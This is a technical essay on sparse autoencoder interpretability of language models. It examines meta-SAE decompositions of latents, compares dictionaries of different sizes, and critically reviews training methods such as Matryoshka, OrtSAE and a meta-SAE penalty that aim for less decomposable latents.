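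Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares latents between pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs. Among latent pairs with a cosine above 0.70, only 42.7% in one comparison and 38.8% in another had the same top-activating position. Agreement rose with similarity, from about 11% for cosines between 0.50 and 0.60 to 60.2% and 52.3% above 0.90. Conversely, in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a latent and its counterparts in two other training runs all responded to the same pattern, although its cosines to them were only 0.65 and 0.79.

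A meta-latent has no activations of its own on text, so these checks can't be run on it directly. The matches show that the two dictionaries contain similar directions, but not that they contain the same features.

### Neighbours are not parts

One can also compare the dictionaries by reading them. These are the latents in the 3,072-latent SAE with the highest cosine similarity to the Einstein latent:

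| Latent in the smaller SAE | Cosine with Einstein |
|---|---|
| Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Four of these closely resemble Einstein's meta-latents. The main omission is the component for words starting with a capital E.

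The nearest latents in the 49,152-latent SAE are less useful as a decomposition of Einstein. They include one for mentions of "physics" (0.50), one for famous scientists and philosophers such as Newton and Hegel (0.49), and the one for Edison. According to the post, Edison is the same kind of thing as Einstein rather than a property of him.

Even in the smaller SAE, a latent's near neighbours can overlap, so a list of them isn't a decomposition. The latent for phrases like "sheet of" has cosines of 0.62, 0.55, 0.50, 0.37 and 0.35 with its five nearest latents. The squares of these cosines add up to 1.20, but they could add up to at most 1 if the five neighbours were at right angles to each other. Some of the neighbours must therefore share part of their direction, and the list counts that part more than once.

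### Sparse regression as an alternative

Sparse regression corrects for this overlap. Let $d$ be a base latent's direction and $u_j$ the directions of the smaller SAE. The task is to find the weights $a_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert d - \sum_j a_j u_j \Big\rVert^2$$

with no more than $k$ of the weights different from zero.

Suppose the two nearest neighbours of "sheet of" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The nearest alone accounts for $0.62^2$, or 38%, of the squared length. The second would account for 30% on its own, but adding it to the nearest raises the total by only 8 percentage points, to 46%. Regression might therefore select a less similar latent instead, if it explains part of the vector that the nearest does not.

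The limit on $k$ is essential because, with 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, there are generally infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a weighted sum. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that whenever a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, a further principle is needed to choose among the possible codes, and that researchers typically choose sparsity. Checking every combination is impractical, since there are about 3.7 trillion ways to choose four latents from 3,072. Researchers instead use methods that build up a good set step by step, or that apply a penalty favouring small sets.

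Besides regression, the original post suggests inference-time optimisation. This keeps an SAE's decoder but searches for the best activation values for each vector separately. Neel Nanda, who co-supervised the work with Lee Sharkey, expected many of the results to look similar with regression, though the team hadn't checked. To him, the main point was that SAE latents aren't atomic, "as shown by one method", and he thought other methods would probably work too.

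Regression might fit the base latents with the smaller SAE's directions better than the replacement test suggests, because that test relied on a retrained encoder. A commenter on the stitching post by Bussmann and Leask argued that a one-layer encoder is too weak to solve the sparse coding problem well, so an SAE's activation values contain errors that a separate search could avoid. A direct test would allow an average of four latents from the smaller SAE per base latent and compare the variance explained with the meta-SAE's 55.47%.

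### Two graphs of the same latents

The main evidence that the dictionaries differ comes from how they group the base latents. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues built two graphs, each with one node for every latent in the 49,152-latent SAE.

The meta-latent graph links two base latents if they share an active meta-latent. The similarity graph links them if both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. The researchers set the threshold so that both graphs had the same number of links.

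The graphs shared 28.92% of their links. (The post says "vertices", but both graphs have the same vertices, so it must mean links.) The researchers conclude that the meta-SAE finds substantially different relationships between latents.

This overlap is still far above chance. If every meta-latent were active on 85 base latents, the meta-latent graph would have about 8.2 million links out of 1.2 billion possible pairs, or 0.7%. Two unrelated graphs of that density would share about 0.7% of their links. Some meta-latents are active more often than others, and the most frequent one alone links about 480,000 pairs. This unevenness would raise the overlap expected by chance, but probably not close to 29%.

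Some of the difference may also come from the linking rules. Suppose a base latent's direction is 0.8 times "square" plus 0.6 times "blue", and the similarity threshold is 0.7. The similarity graph would link it to other squares but not to other blue shapes. A meta-SAE with directions for "square" and "blue" would use both, so the meta-latent graph would include both kinds of link. The graphs would differ even if the two dictionaries had identical directions.

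Applying one rule to both dictionaries would remove this problem. For example, the researchers could have built a graph from the version of the meta-SAE with replaced directions. Comparing two meta-SAEs trained from different random seeds would also help. EleutherAI found that ordinary SAEs can differ in nearly half their latents when only the seed changes, so two meta-SAEs might not share all their links.

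Leask and colleagues' conference paper omits the graphs and reports only the similarities. The original post is more cautious and lists the relationship between meta-latents and the latents of smaller SAEs as something the researchers don't yet understand well.

### Counting latents or counting text

Meta-latents should differ somewhat from the latents of a smaller dictionary. A concept's influence on training an ordinary SAE depends on how often it occurs in text, whereas each base latent counts once when training a meta-SAE.

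*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) makes the role of frequency explicit for an idealised SAE. If features occupy separate subspaces at right angles and each latent serves only one feature, the expected loss is a sum with one term per feature:

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is present, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the best loss achievable for that feature with $n_i$ latents. Compound latents break the assumption that each latent serves one feature, but the effect of frequency doesn't depend on that assumption. A meta-SAE's loss has no $p_i$, and a feature's weight in it depends instead on how many base latents contain the feature.

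Based on this difference, a commenter on the original post predicted that a meta-SAE would have coarser latents than an ordinary SAE of the same size for concepts that are common in text, and finer latents for rare concepts that the base SAE had still seen often enough to learn. The commenter expected the ordinary SAE to reconstruct activations better, but didn't think this made its latents more fundamental.

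The coloured shapes show how large the effect can be. Suppose a small dictionary has only one latent for both blue squares and blue circles, whose compound directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. In the text, blue squares are nine times as common. Minimising the squared error gives these directions:

| Cosine with | Ordinary latent | Meta-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.999 | 0.87 |
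| Blue circle | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Blue | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The ordinary latent is almost a copy of the common compound, while the meta-latent lies halfway between the two and is closer to "blue". Yet the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as a match despite this difference.

The astronomy component of Einstein may be an example. The latent in the smaller SAE is active mostly on words for the Moon, Earth, planets and asteroids. The matching meta-latent covers a wider range, including galaxies, black holes, astronauts and Star Wars. One would expect this if the smaller SAE favoured the most common terms, although it is only one case.

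Nanda found the commenter's prediction plausible but thought the direction of the difference wasn't obvious. He pointed out that meta-SAE training also favors features that split into many base latents, because such features help reconstruct many directions. Common concepts, such as the word "the", often split the most, so this could work against the prediction. A concept's frequency in text would then still affect the meta-SAE through the number of base latents the concept splits into.

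Equal weighting also can't recover what the base SAE missed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly. A meta-SAE learns from the base SAE's decoder directions, so it can't learn a concept that those directions don't reflect at all.

### Why a compound can look novel

Stitching and meta-SAEs seem to give conflicting results for latents like Einstein. The stitching rule classifies Einstein as novel relative to the 3,072-latent SAE because its highest cosine similarity with any latent in that SAE is only 0.39. The meta-SAE, however, decomposes it largely into familiar parts. A calculation that appears in neither project shows how both results can be true.

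Suppose a latent is the sum of $k$ equally strong parts with directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, all of length one and at right angles. Its direction is

$$d = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

so its cosine with each part is $d \cdot u_j = 1/\sqrt{k}$:

| Number of equal parts | Cosine with each part |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.41 |

Only the two-part compound passes the threshold of 0.7. The stitching rule would label all the larger ones novel, even if the smaller SAE already had a latent for every part. A base latent has four active meta-latents on average, so this could happen to most compounds. Real decompositions are also incomplete, which lowers the cosines further. If four equal parts cover only 55% of a latent's squared length, its cosine with each is about 0.37, below even the threshold of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for the Gemma SAEs.

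The result changes if the parts are unequal or related. A latent with one dominant part can pass the threshold through that part alone. Three equal parts with pairwise cosines of 0.3 would also pass, because each has a cosine of 0.73 with the compound.

A low cosine therefore doesn't establish that a latent carries new information. Inserting the latent into the smaller SAE is a better test. If the smaller SAE already supplies a share $s$ of what the latent adds, the insertion changes the squared error by $f^2(2s - 1)$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. A pure compound of parts that the smaller SAE already reconstructs well has $s = 1$, so inserting it would raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 latents that Bussmann and Leask labelled novel raised the error, so few of them can be pure compounds of this kind.

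The Einstein latent could raise or lower the error. If the smaller SAE supplies about as much of the latent as the meta-latents do, $s$ is between 0.37 and 0.55, a range that includes the break-even point of 0.5. The latent could have parts that the smaller SAE already represents and still add enough new information to lower the error.

### From one "talk" latent to seven

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also followed a latent as it split, using the meta-SAE they had trained on the pooled directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-latents of this meta-SAE can describe latents from dictionaries of different sizes.

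The SAE with 24,576 latents has one that fires on the word "talk". It has a single active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, the researchers found seven latents with a cosine above 0.7 to it, of which they list six:

| Narrower latent | Meta-latents besides "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
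| "talk" at the start of a sentence | Imperative verbs |
| "talk" in phrases like "let's talk about" | "let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" in phrases like "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
| "talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

All six keep the original meta-latent, and five add at least one other meta-latent. Most of the additions fit the narrower use of the word, though the one for profane language is puzzling. On this account, splitting a latent means adding components to it.

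The selection rule makes part of this pattern almost inevitable. The researchers picked latents whose cosine similarity with the broad one was above 0.7. If the broad latent points in nearly the same direction as its only meta-latent, that direction must account for about half or more of each narrower latent's squared length, so it would be surprising if the meta-latent were not active. The additions are more informative because the rule didn't determine them.

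The broad latent may have only one component largely because of the pooled training data, as the researchers suspect. A direction present in all eight SAEs contributes eight training examples, while a direction found only in the largest SAE contributes one. The meta-SAE may therefore give a recurring direction its own meta-latent whether or not that direction is simple. Training on a pool that counts each recurring direction once would show how much of this pattern comes from repetition.

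## Can a dictionary be trained so that its latents resist decomposition?

If large dictionaries build their latents from shared parts, a better training method might produce latents that a meta-SAE can't break down as easily. Researchers have tried several such methods since 2025. To measure the results, some train a meta-SAE on each dictionary and compare how much each meta-SAE explains.

### Comparing two dictionaries

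Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs. Training a Matryoshka SAE minimises several reconstruction errors at once: one using only the first 2,304 latents, one using the first 4,608, and so on up to all 36,864. The early latents therefore have to describe the input without the later, more specialised ones.

The Einstein example shows why this should reduce composition. The activation vector is $e + g + p$. Suppose the smallest group has latents for German and physicist but not for Einstein. If both fire, that group's squared error is 1, because only $e$ is missing. If neither fires because a later group has a compound Einstein latent, the error is 3. Nested training therefore keeps the general latents active, which leaves only $e$ for the Einstein latent to add.

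To test this, Bussmann and colleagues trained five ordinary SAEs that matched the nested groups in size and sparsity. For each dictionary, they then trained a meta-SAE a quarter of the dictionary's size. At the largest dictionary size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The percentage for ordinary SAEs rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka percentage stayed roughly constant.

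A lower figure suggests less composition because a small meta-dictionary can only reconstruct the latents well if many of them share parts. For example, six meta-latents can rebuild all nine coloured-shape compounds exactly. If the nine directions were orthogonal instead, six meta-latents could explain at most 75% of the variance.

A meta-SAE can score above zero without finding any shared parts, though. If it is a quarter of the size of its base, it could copy a quarter of the latents and ignore the rest. This would explain 25% of the variance if the decoder directions have equal lengths and average out to about zero, so 42% is closer to "no shared parts" than it looks. For the much smaller GPT-2 meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues, copying would explain only about 5% of the variance, out of the 55% it explains in total.

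A high score is also ambiguous. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes it as a sign of both redundant and composite latents, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

A low score also doesn't prove that latents are simple. Random directions would resist decomposition very well, and so would a dictionary with latents only for blue square, red circle and green triangle. Each of these latents combines a color and a shape, but they have no color or shape in common for a meta-SAE to extract. The score is informative only if the dictionary also reconstructs activations well and has latents that people can interpret.

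Matryoshka SAEs do fairly well on both counts. With 40 active latents per token, a larger version for Gemma 2 2B explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary SAE. Its latents were about as easy to interpret as the ordinary SAE's, but training took about 50% longer.

The small loss in accuracy seems inherent to the method. When Bussmann and colleagues gave less weight to the errors of the small groups, the reconstructions became about as useful to the language model as those of an ordinary SAE, but absorption got worse and the SAE isolated concepts less well.

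### Training the base SAE against a meta-SAE

Matryoshka training never uses a meta-SAE, so the comparison is a fairly independent check. Levinson instead builds the meta-SAE into training. The base SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. A perfect reconstruction gives $p_i = 1$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared error of 0.45 gives 0.64. The base SAE minimises its usual loss plus the average penalty over all $m$ latents, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda_2$:

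$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

Training alternates between the two networks. The base SAE takes ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and then the meta-SAE takes five steps to catch up with the new decoder directions. During the base SAE's steps, training treats $\hat{d}_i$ as a constant. The penalty therefore pushes each direction away from its own reconstruction, by an amount proportional to

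$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,p_i\,(d_i - \hat{d}_i)$$

Suppose the Einstein latent's direction is $(e + g + p)/\sqrt{3}$, where $g$ is the direction for "German", $p$ is the direction for "physicist", and $e$ is the part specific to Einstein. If the meta-SAE has directions for $g$ and $p$, it reconstructs the latent as $(g + p)/\sqrt{3}$, leaving an error of $e/\sqrt{3}$. The penalty pushes the latent towards $e$. Other latents must then supply "German" and "physicist" to keep the main dictionary's reconstruction accurate.

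The blue-square latent, by contrast, gets no push if the meta-SAE has directions for blue and square. The meta-SAE then rebuilds the compound exactly, so the penalty is at its maximum but $d_i - \hat{d}_i$ is zero. A simple latent for blue, which the meta-SAE can also rebuild exactly, gets no push either, so the penalty alone doesn't move a pure compound towards either of its parts. Real reconstructions are imperfect, so there is always some push, but it points towards whatever the meta-SAE has failed to capture, which could be a specific feature or noise.

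### What joint training changed

Levinson tested the method at layer 20 of GPT-2 large, training a base SAE with 20,480 latents (64 active on average) on 100 million tokens of web text, and compared it with an ordinary SAE trained with the same data and settings but no penalty.

The main measure was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two latents' firing patterns. If two latents each fire on 100 of 1,000 tokens, chance alone would make them fire together on 10, which gives a phi of 0. If they fire together on 19, phi is 0.1. Levinson averaged its absolute value over all 210 million or so pairs of latents, on 35 million new tokens. These are the changes relative to the ordinary SAE:

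| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% |

The best setting reduced co-occurrence by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. When Levinson replaced GPT-2's activations with this SAE's reconstructions, prediction loss rose by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

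Levinson calls the extra reconstruction error negligible because it is tiny compared with the average activation vector's length of 133. But the two numbers are probably on different scales. An error of about 0.1 on vectors that long should barely change the model's predictions, yet even the ordinary SAE made them noticeably worse.

Levinson also tested how well a language model could describe the latents. A judge model read a latent's description and two examples, one real and one with the most strongly activating tokens replaced at random, and had to pick the real one. Scores run from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The average was 0.248 for the jointly trained SAE and 0.230 for the other SAE, or roughly 62.4% and 61.5% correct. When Levinson paired each latent with its closest match in the other SAE, the latent from the jointly trained SAE scored higher in 51.6% of pairs.

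With more than 20,000 pairs, this improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Levinson reports no systematic change in a control with the penalty set to zero, which suggests that the penalty matters. However, there is no figure for how much the average score varies between ordinary SAEs.

The results for Gemma 2 9B are weaker still, and Levinson describes them only as directional. The SAEs had not finished training, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. One of the six settings, which also did best on GPT-2 large, clearly improved the description score, by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents. Gemma's prediction loss without any SAE was also oddly high, at 7.12, about twice the 3.47 of GPT-2 large, a much weaker model. The two models tokenize text differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap in favor of the weaker model may point to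 a fault in the evaluation.

### How much of the gain remains?

The size of the 7.5% reduction depends on the choice of baseline. The ordinary SAE used as the baseline scored $2.27 \times 10^{-3}$ on the co-occurrence measure, so a 7.5% reduction gives about $2.10 \times 10^{-3}$. Levinson also measured four independently trained ordinary SAEs, which averaged $2.15 \times 10^{-3}$ and varied by only about $0.01 \times 10^{-3}$. The reduced value is only 2.3% below that average.

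Measured against the average of the four SAEs, less than a third of the gain remains. Only the best of the nine settings has lower co-occurrence than that average, which is 5.3% below the chosen baseline. The remaining 2.3% is still several times the variation between runs, so it may be real. But the gap between the chosen baseline and the average is about twelve times that variation, and Levinson doesn't explain it. If the four SAEs were trained or evaluated differently from the baseline, they may not be the right comparison either.

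The table contradicts Levinson's further claim that the effect "scales monotonically" with the penalty weight, meaning that a heavier penalty always reduces co-occurrence more. At the heaviest weight, co-occurrence rose for every value of $\sigma^2$, and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that too heavy a penalty forces directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. If so, some overlap between decoder directions is correct, and a method that removes all of it would misrepresent the model.

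A more basic problem is that co-occurrence can change in the wrong direction. This happens with the coloured shapes when all nine combinations are equally common. No two of the nine compound latents fire together, so every pair has a phi of −0.125 and the average absolute value is 0.125. Among the six simple latents, the nine pairs of a colour and a shape are independent and have a phi of 0. The other six pairs, such as blue and red, never fire together and have a phi of −0.5. The average absolute value is therefore 0.2, which makes the simple dictionary look worse.

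This happens because, when two latents never fire together, phi depends on their firing rates, although Levinson says that changes in firing rates alone can't affect it. The effect should be much smaller in a large dictionary, where most latents fire rarely. But features that imply one another cause a similar problem. A latent for $e$ that works alongside German and physicist latents must fire with them, while a compound Einstein latent can replace them. Levinson accepts that dividing a latent can raise or lower co-occurrence, but argues that most of the average comes from many small overlaps between directions that should be independent.

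A more direct test would be to train a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and compare the variance explained, as Bussmann and colleagues did. Levinson doesn't report this. The meta-SAE needs to be new because the base SAE might have learned to resist decomposition only by the one it was trained against.

### Two senses of a word are not two components

In Levinson's examples, joint training gives different meanings of a word separate latents. The ordinary SAE for GPT-2 large has one latent for "too", while the jointly trained SAE has one for excess, as in "too hot", and another for addition, as in "me too". On Gemma, one latent for "cookies" became one for baking and two for web tracking.

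The "cookies" latent fires on food *or* web technology, so this change separates alternative meanings. The Einstein decomposition suggests a different change, which would separate meanings that a latent combines, such as science *and* Germany *and* fame. Separating alternatives narrows each latent's meaning but doesn't necessarily make it simpler.

Suppose the model represents the word "cookies" with the direction $w$, the food context with $f$, and the technology context with $t$, all orthogonal unit vectors. The new latents would point along $(w + f)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w + t)/\sqrt{2}$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, and a meta-SAE could still find the shared word. To isolate the components, the dictionary would need one latent for the word in either sense, and general latents for food and technology that also fire on other words. The "talk" latent of GPT-2 small split similarly in a larger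 ordinary SAE, and the narrower latents had more components than the original.

The reported correlations also show that the senses did not separate completely. If two latents never fire together, the squares of their correlations with a third can't sum to more than 1. The two new "too" latents have correlations of 0.710 and 0.799 with the old one, and the squares sum to 1.14. The new latents must therefore sometimes fire on the same token, and the correlation (phi) between them must be at least 0.14.

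The overlap is larger for "cookies". The baking latent and one of the web latents have correlations of 0.741 and 0.875 with the original, so the phi between them must be at least 0.32. The description of that web latent as "weaker for food mentions" also implies that it responds to food. The correlations for "let" are more encouraging. One latent became three, for suggestions ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission. The squares of their correlations with the original add up to 0.90, so these latents could be entirely separate.

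The examples don't show a gain in interpretability either. The original "too" latent scored 0.727 on the description test, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

The comparison also lacks a control for ordinary variation between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found differences between SAEs trained on the same data, so another ordinary SAE might have separate latents for the two kinds of cookies by chance. Running the same search between two ordinary SAEs would show how often this happens. Searching in reverse, for senses that the ordinary SAE separates and the jointly trained one merges, would show whether joint training separates senses more often than it merges them.

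Levinson says that some compounds, such as Einstein, may be a good use of a latent. The concern is with uses such as steering, where amplifying a latent with two meanings could affect contexts unrelated to the intended meaning. Separating word senses could help there, even if the new latents are no more atomic than the old ones.

### Penalising similar pairs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, use a simpler penalty that needs no meta-SAE. OrtSAE is short for orthogonal sparse autoencoder. For each latent, the penalty takes the cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour, squares it, and averages the result over the dictionary:

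$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents at every step would be slow, so each training step randomly divides the dictionary into eight new groups and searches for neighbours only within each group. A latent and its true nearest neighbour are in the same group in about one step out of eight, which is often enough for the penalty to work.

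In the coloured-shape example, every compound has a nearest neighbour at a cosine of 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. The simple directions are at right angles and have no penalty. Korznikov and colleagues weight the penalty by 0.25, which, with the earlier L1 penalty, would raise the compound dictionary's loss from 0.139 to 0.202, just above the simple dictionary's 0.195. OrtSAE uses BatchTopK rather than an L1 penalty, so this is only an illustration of how a modest penalty can reverse the preference for compounds.

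Compounds with many parts are harder to detect. A latent with six equal parts has a cosine of only 0.41 with each, so the penalty is small, even though a meta-SAE could rebuild the latent exactly. Levinson's penalty has an advantage here in principle, because it covers combinations of directions as well as pairs.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the outcome with meta-SAEs, again a quarter of the size of the base and with four active latents on average. They call the variance explained the "composition rate". These are their results for layer 20 of two models, with 70 active latents per token:

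| | Variance of activations explained | Cosine with nearest latent | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| L1 penalty | 78.4% | 0.549 | 52.7% |
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 49.0% |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 34.9% |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 34.0% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | |
| L1 penalty | 70.4% | 0.517 | 41.3% |
| BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.327 | 46.1% |
| Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 32.3% |
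| OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 31.6% |

On both models, OrtSAE reduced the composition rate by almost a third compared with BatchTopK, while losing only 0.7 percentage points of reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs resisted decomposition about as well as OrtSAE but reconstructed less accurately. OrtSAE's effect was smaller at layer 12 of Gemma, where the composition rate fell by 6 points, or about 15%.

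OrtSAE also adds little training time, between 4% and 11% depending on the number of groups, when the penalty is computed only at every fifth step. In the same tests, the Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer to train than BatchTopK, much less than the 50% that Bussmann and colleagues reported.

Some of the fall in the composition rate follows almost automatically from the penalty, because nearly orthogonal directions share little for a meta-SAE to find. Rewriting ordinary latents in terms of OrtSAE latents gives better evidence. An ordinary latent for the word "Queen" is close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same word and one for royal titles in general. A latent for "jaw" splits into latents for "jaw", the mouth, and the letters "aw". The royal latent also covers other words, so this comes much closer to isolating shared components than Levinson's word senses do. However, Korznikov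 and colleagues chose examples in which the sum had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original, and they don't report how many latents met this standard.

The penalty also produced latents unlike any in the ordinary SAE. About 9% of OrtSAE latents had no counterpart in the ordinary SAE with a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary SAE's latents when matched against OrtSAE. Korznikov and colleagues count the unmatched OrtSAE latents as new features. But a penalty that pushes directions apart might also push some into parts of the space that mean little, and they don't report a separate interpretability score for the unmatched latents. Across a general sample of 1,000 latents, OrtSAE was about as interpretable as BatchTopK.

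Less decomposable dictionaries do not consistently do better in practical tests. One test measures whether deleting latents can remove a misleading association, such as the link between gender and profession in a biased training set. On Llama, the Matryoshka SAE scored highest at 0.191, followed by OrtSAE at 0.151 and BatchTopK at 0.103, even though the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly higher composition rate than OrtSAE. On RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of a city without changing the others, all three were about equal. If compound latents were the main obstacle to precise edits, we would expect the less decomposable dictionaries to do better.

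### Other penalties and the limits of orthogonality

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a penalty on the latents' activations, computed for each latent and its nearest neighbour over a whole batch of inputs. Suppose a feature is present in two inputs with a strength of 1. If one latent covers both, its activations have a length of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ over the batch. If two latents cover one input each, their lengths add up to 2. The usual L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so only the batch penalty favours keeping the feature in one latent. To avoid merging unrelated features, the method multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two latents.

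On Gemma 2 2B, this preserved reconstruction and gave slightly less similar decoder directions than OrtSAE. Jin and colleagues count that as less composition, but they measured only the cosine with the nearest latent and didn't train a meta-SAE. The two measures can rank SAEs differently. In the Llama results above, latents in the SAE with an L1 penalty are much more similar to their nearest neighbours than those in BatchTopK, but the composition rate is lower. The cosine is also part of the C2R loss, so training lowers it directly.

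Other designs apply the idea more broadly or more selectively. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between all pairs of decoder directions, to make edits to one feature less likely to disturb others. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the encoder row of one general latent and the decoder direction of another, to prevent duplicates such as several latents for "dog".

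All these penalties assume that separate features should have nearly perpendicular directions, but the model's own features may not. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately aligned. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) therefore imposes a weaker condition. Its SAE selects latents one at a time, subtracts what each one explains, and chooses the next to fit what is left. Each selected latent is perpendicular to the remainder after its subtraction, but related latents in the dictionary can still overlap. For example, latents for "dog" and "cat" could share a direction for animals, which OrtSAE would discourage.

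### Is a special penalty necessary?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a reason to think ordinary training could be enough to produce latents that resist decomposition. Suppose someone must describe each day's view with a limited vocabulary and usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk. They could invent the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree alone they would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", to correct the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would describe both views, also with only two words.

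The theory includes a theorem to this effect. If a set of atomic features describes every activation exactly, using at most $K$ at a time, no other dictionary can do so with a limit below $K$. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are atomic features must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

The theorem does not cover the coloured-shape data, where nine compounds describe every input exactly using one latent per input, while the simple dictionary needs two. It requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. In the coloured-shape data, no input is both blue and red, and blue and square always have the same strength. How much sparse training favours compounds therefore depends on how often features in real text occur together in fixed proportions.

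The theory also requires a suitable limit on the number of active latents, which may explain part of the variation in the meta-SAE scores. Bussmann and colleagues found that the composition rate of ordinary SAEs rose with dictionary size, though one would expect it to fall if larger dictionaries were recovering atomic features. But those SAEs had only 22 to 32 active latents per token. At layer 12, Korznikov and colleagues tested an ordinary SAE with 70 active latents and a dictionary nearly twice as large as the largest one Bussmann and colleagues tested. Its composition rate was about 40%, compared with 55% for that largest SAE. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that allowing more active latents could achieve some of what the penalties do.

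## Does a sparse decomposition show that a latent is not a basic unit?

Attempts to make dictionaries resist decomposition usually assume that a latent with parts isn't a basic unit. The argument behind this assumption has three steps:

1. Many decoder directions in a large SAE are approximately sums of a few interpretable directions.
2. If the latents were atomic, their directions would not have such decompositions.
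3. So many of the latents are not atomic.

The decompositions exist, although they leave nearly half of the variance unexplained and some of their parts have no clear meaning. Most objections are to the claim that atomic latents would not decompose this way.

### Would an ideal dictionary decompose too?

A reader of *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* doubted that a sparse decomposition shows that a latent is not a basic unit. The reader suggested that a small meta-SAE might fit even an idealised dictionary with some error, if discarding rare events or properties added little to that error. Neel Nanda replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. He wasn't sure that such a dictionary is possible or desirable.

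If "ideal" means unrelated, the results support Nanda's view. A meta-SAE gives every base latent the same weight, so ignoring a latent that is rare in text adds as much to its error as ignoring a common one. Suppose an ideal dictionary had 49,152 random directions spread evenly through GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents would copy a few of them and approximate the rest, which would explain roughly 10% of the variance, far less than the 55% that Leask and colleagues report.

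However, Nanda's reply defines "ideal" latents partly by their lack of structure. The claim that atomic latents would not decompose is then true by definition, and the argument shows only that real latents are related to each other. Latents can be related without being made of smaller parts. If the model gives related features similar directions, an accurate dictionary will also have structure, and a meta-SAE will find it.

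### Choosing the right random directions

The 10% estimate assumes that random directions spread evenly through the space. Real decoder directions may concentrate in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to approximate. If the base directions and the meta-latents were all random within the same 50 dimensions, the four best-matching meta-latents would cover about half of a typical direction's squared length. A result near 55% would then be possible without any shared parts.

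A fairer null comparison would train a meta-SAE with the same settings on 49,152 random vectors, drawn with the same mean and covariance as the real decoder directions and rescaled to length one. These vectors would vary along the same dimensions as the real ones, but they would not be sums of a few parts. Only the difference between the two meta-SAEs' scores would count as evidence of sparse structure.

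Neither the original post nor Leask and colleagues report this comparison. The post includes a baseline that replaces the meta-latents with random directions but keeps the base directions the same. This tests whether the choice of meta-latents matters, but not whether base directions without parts would decompose equally well.

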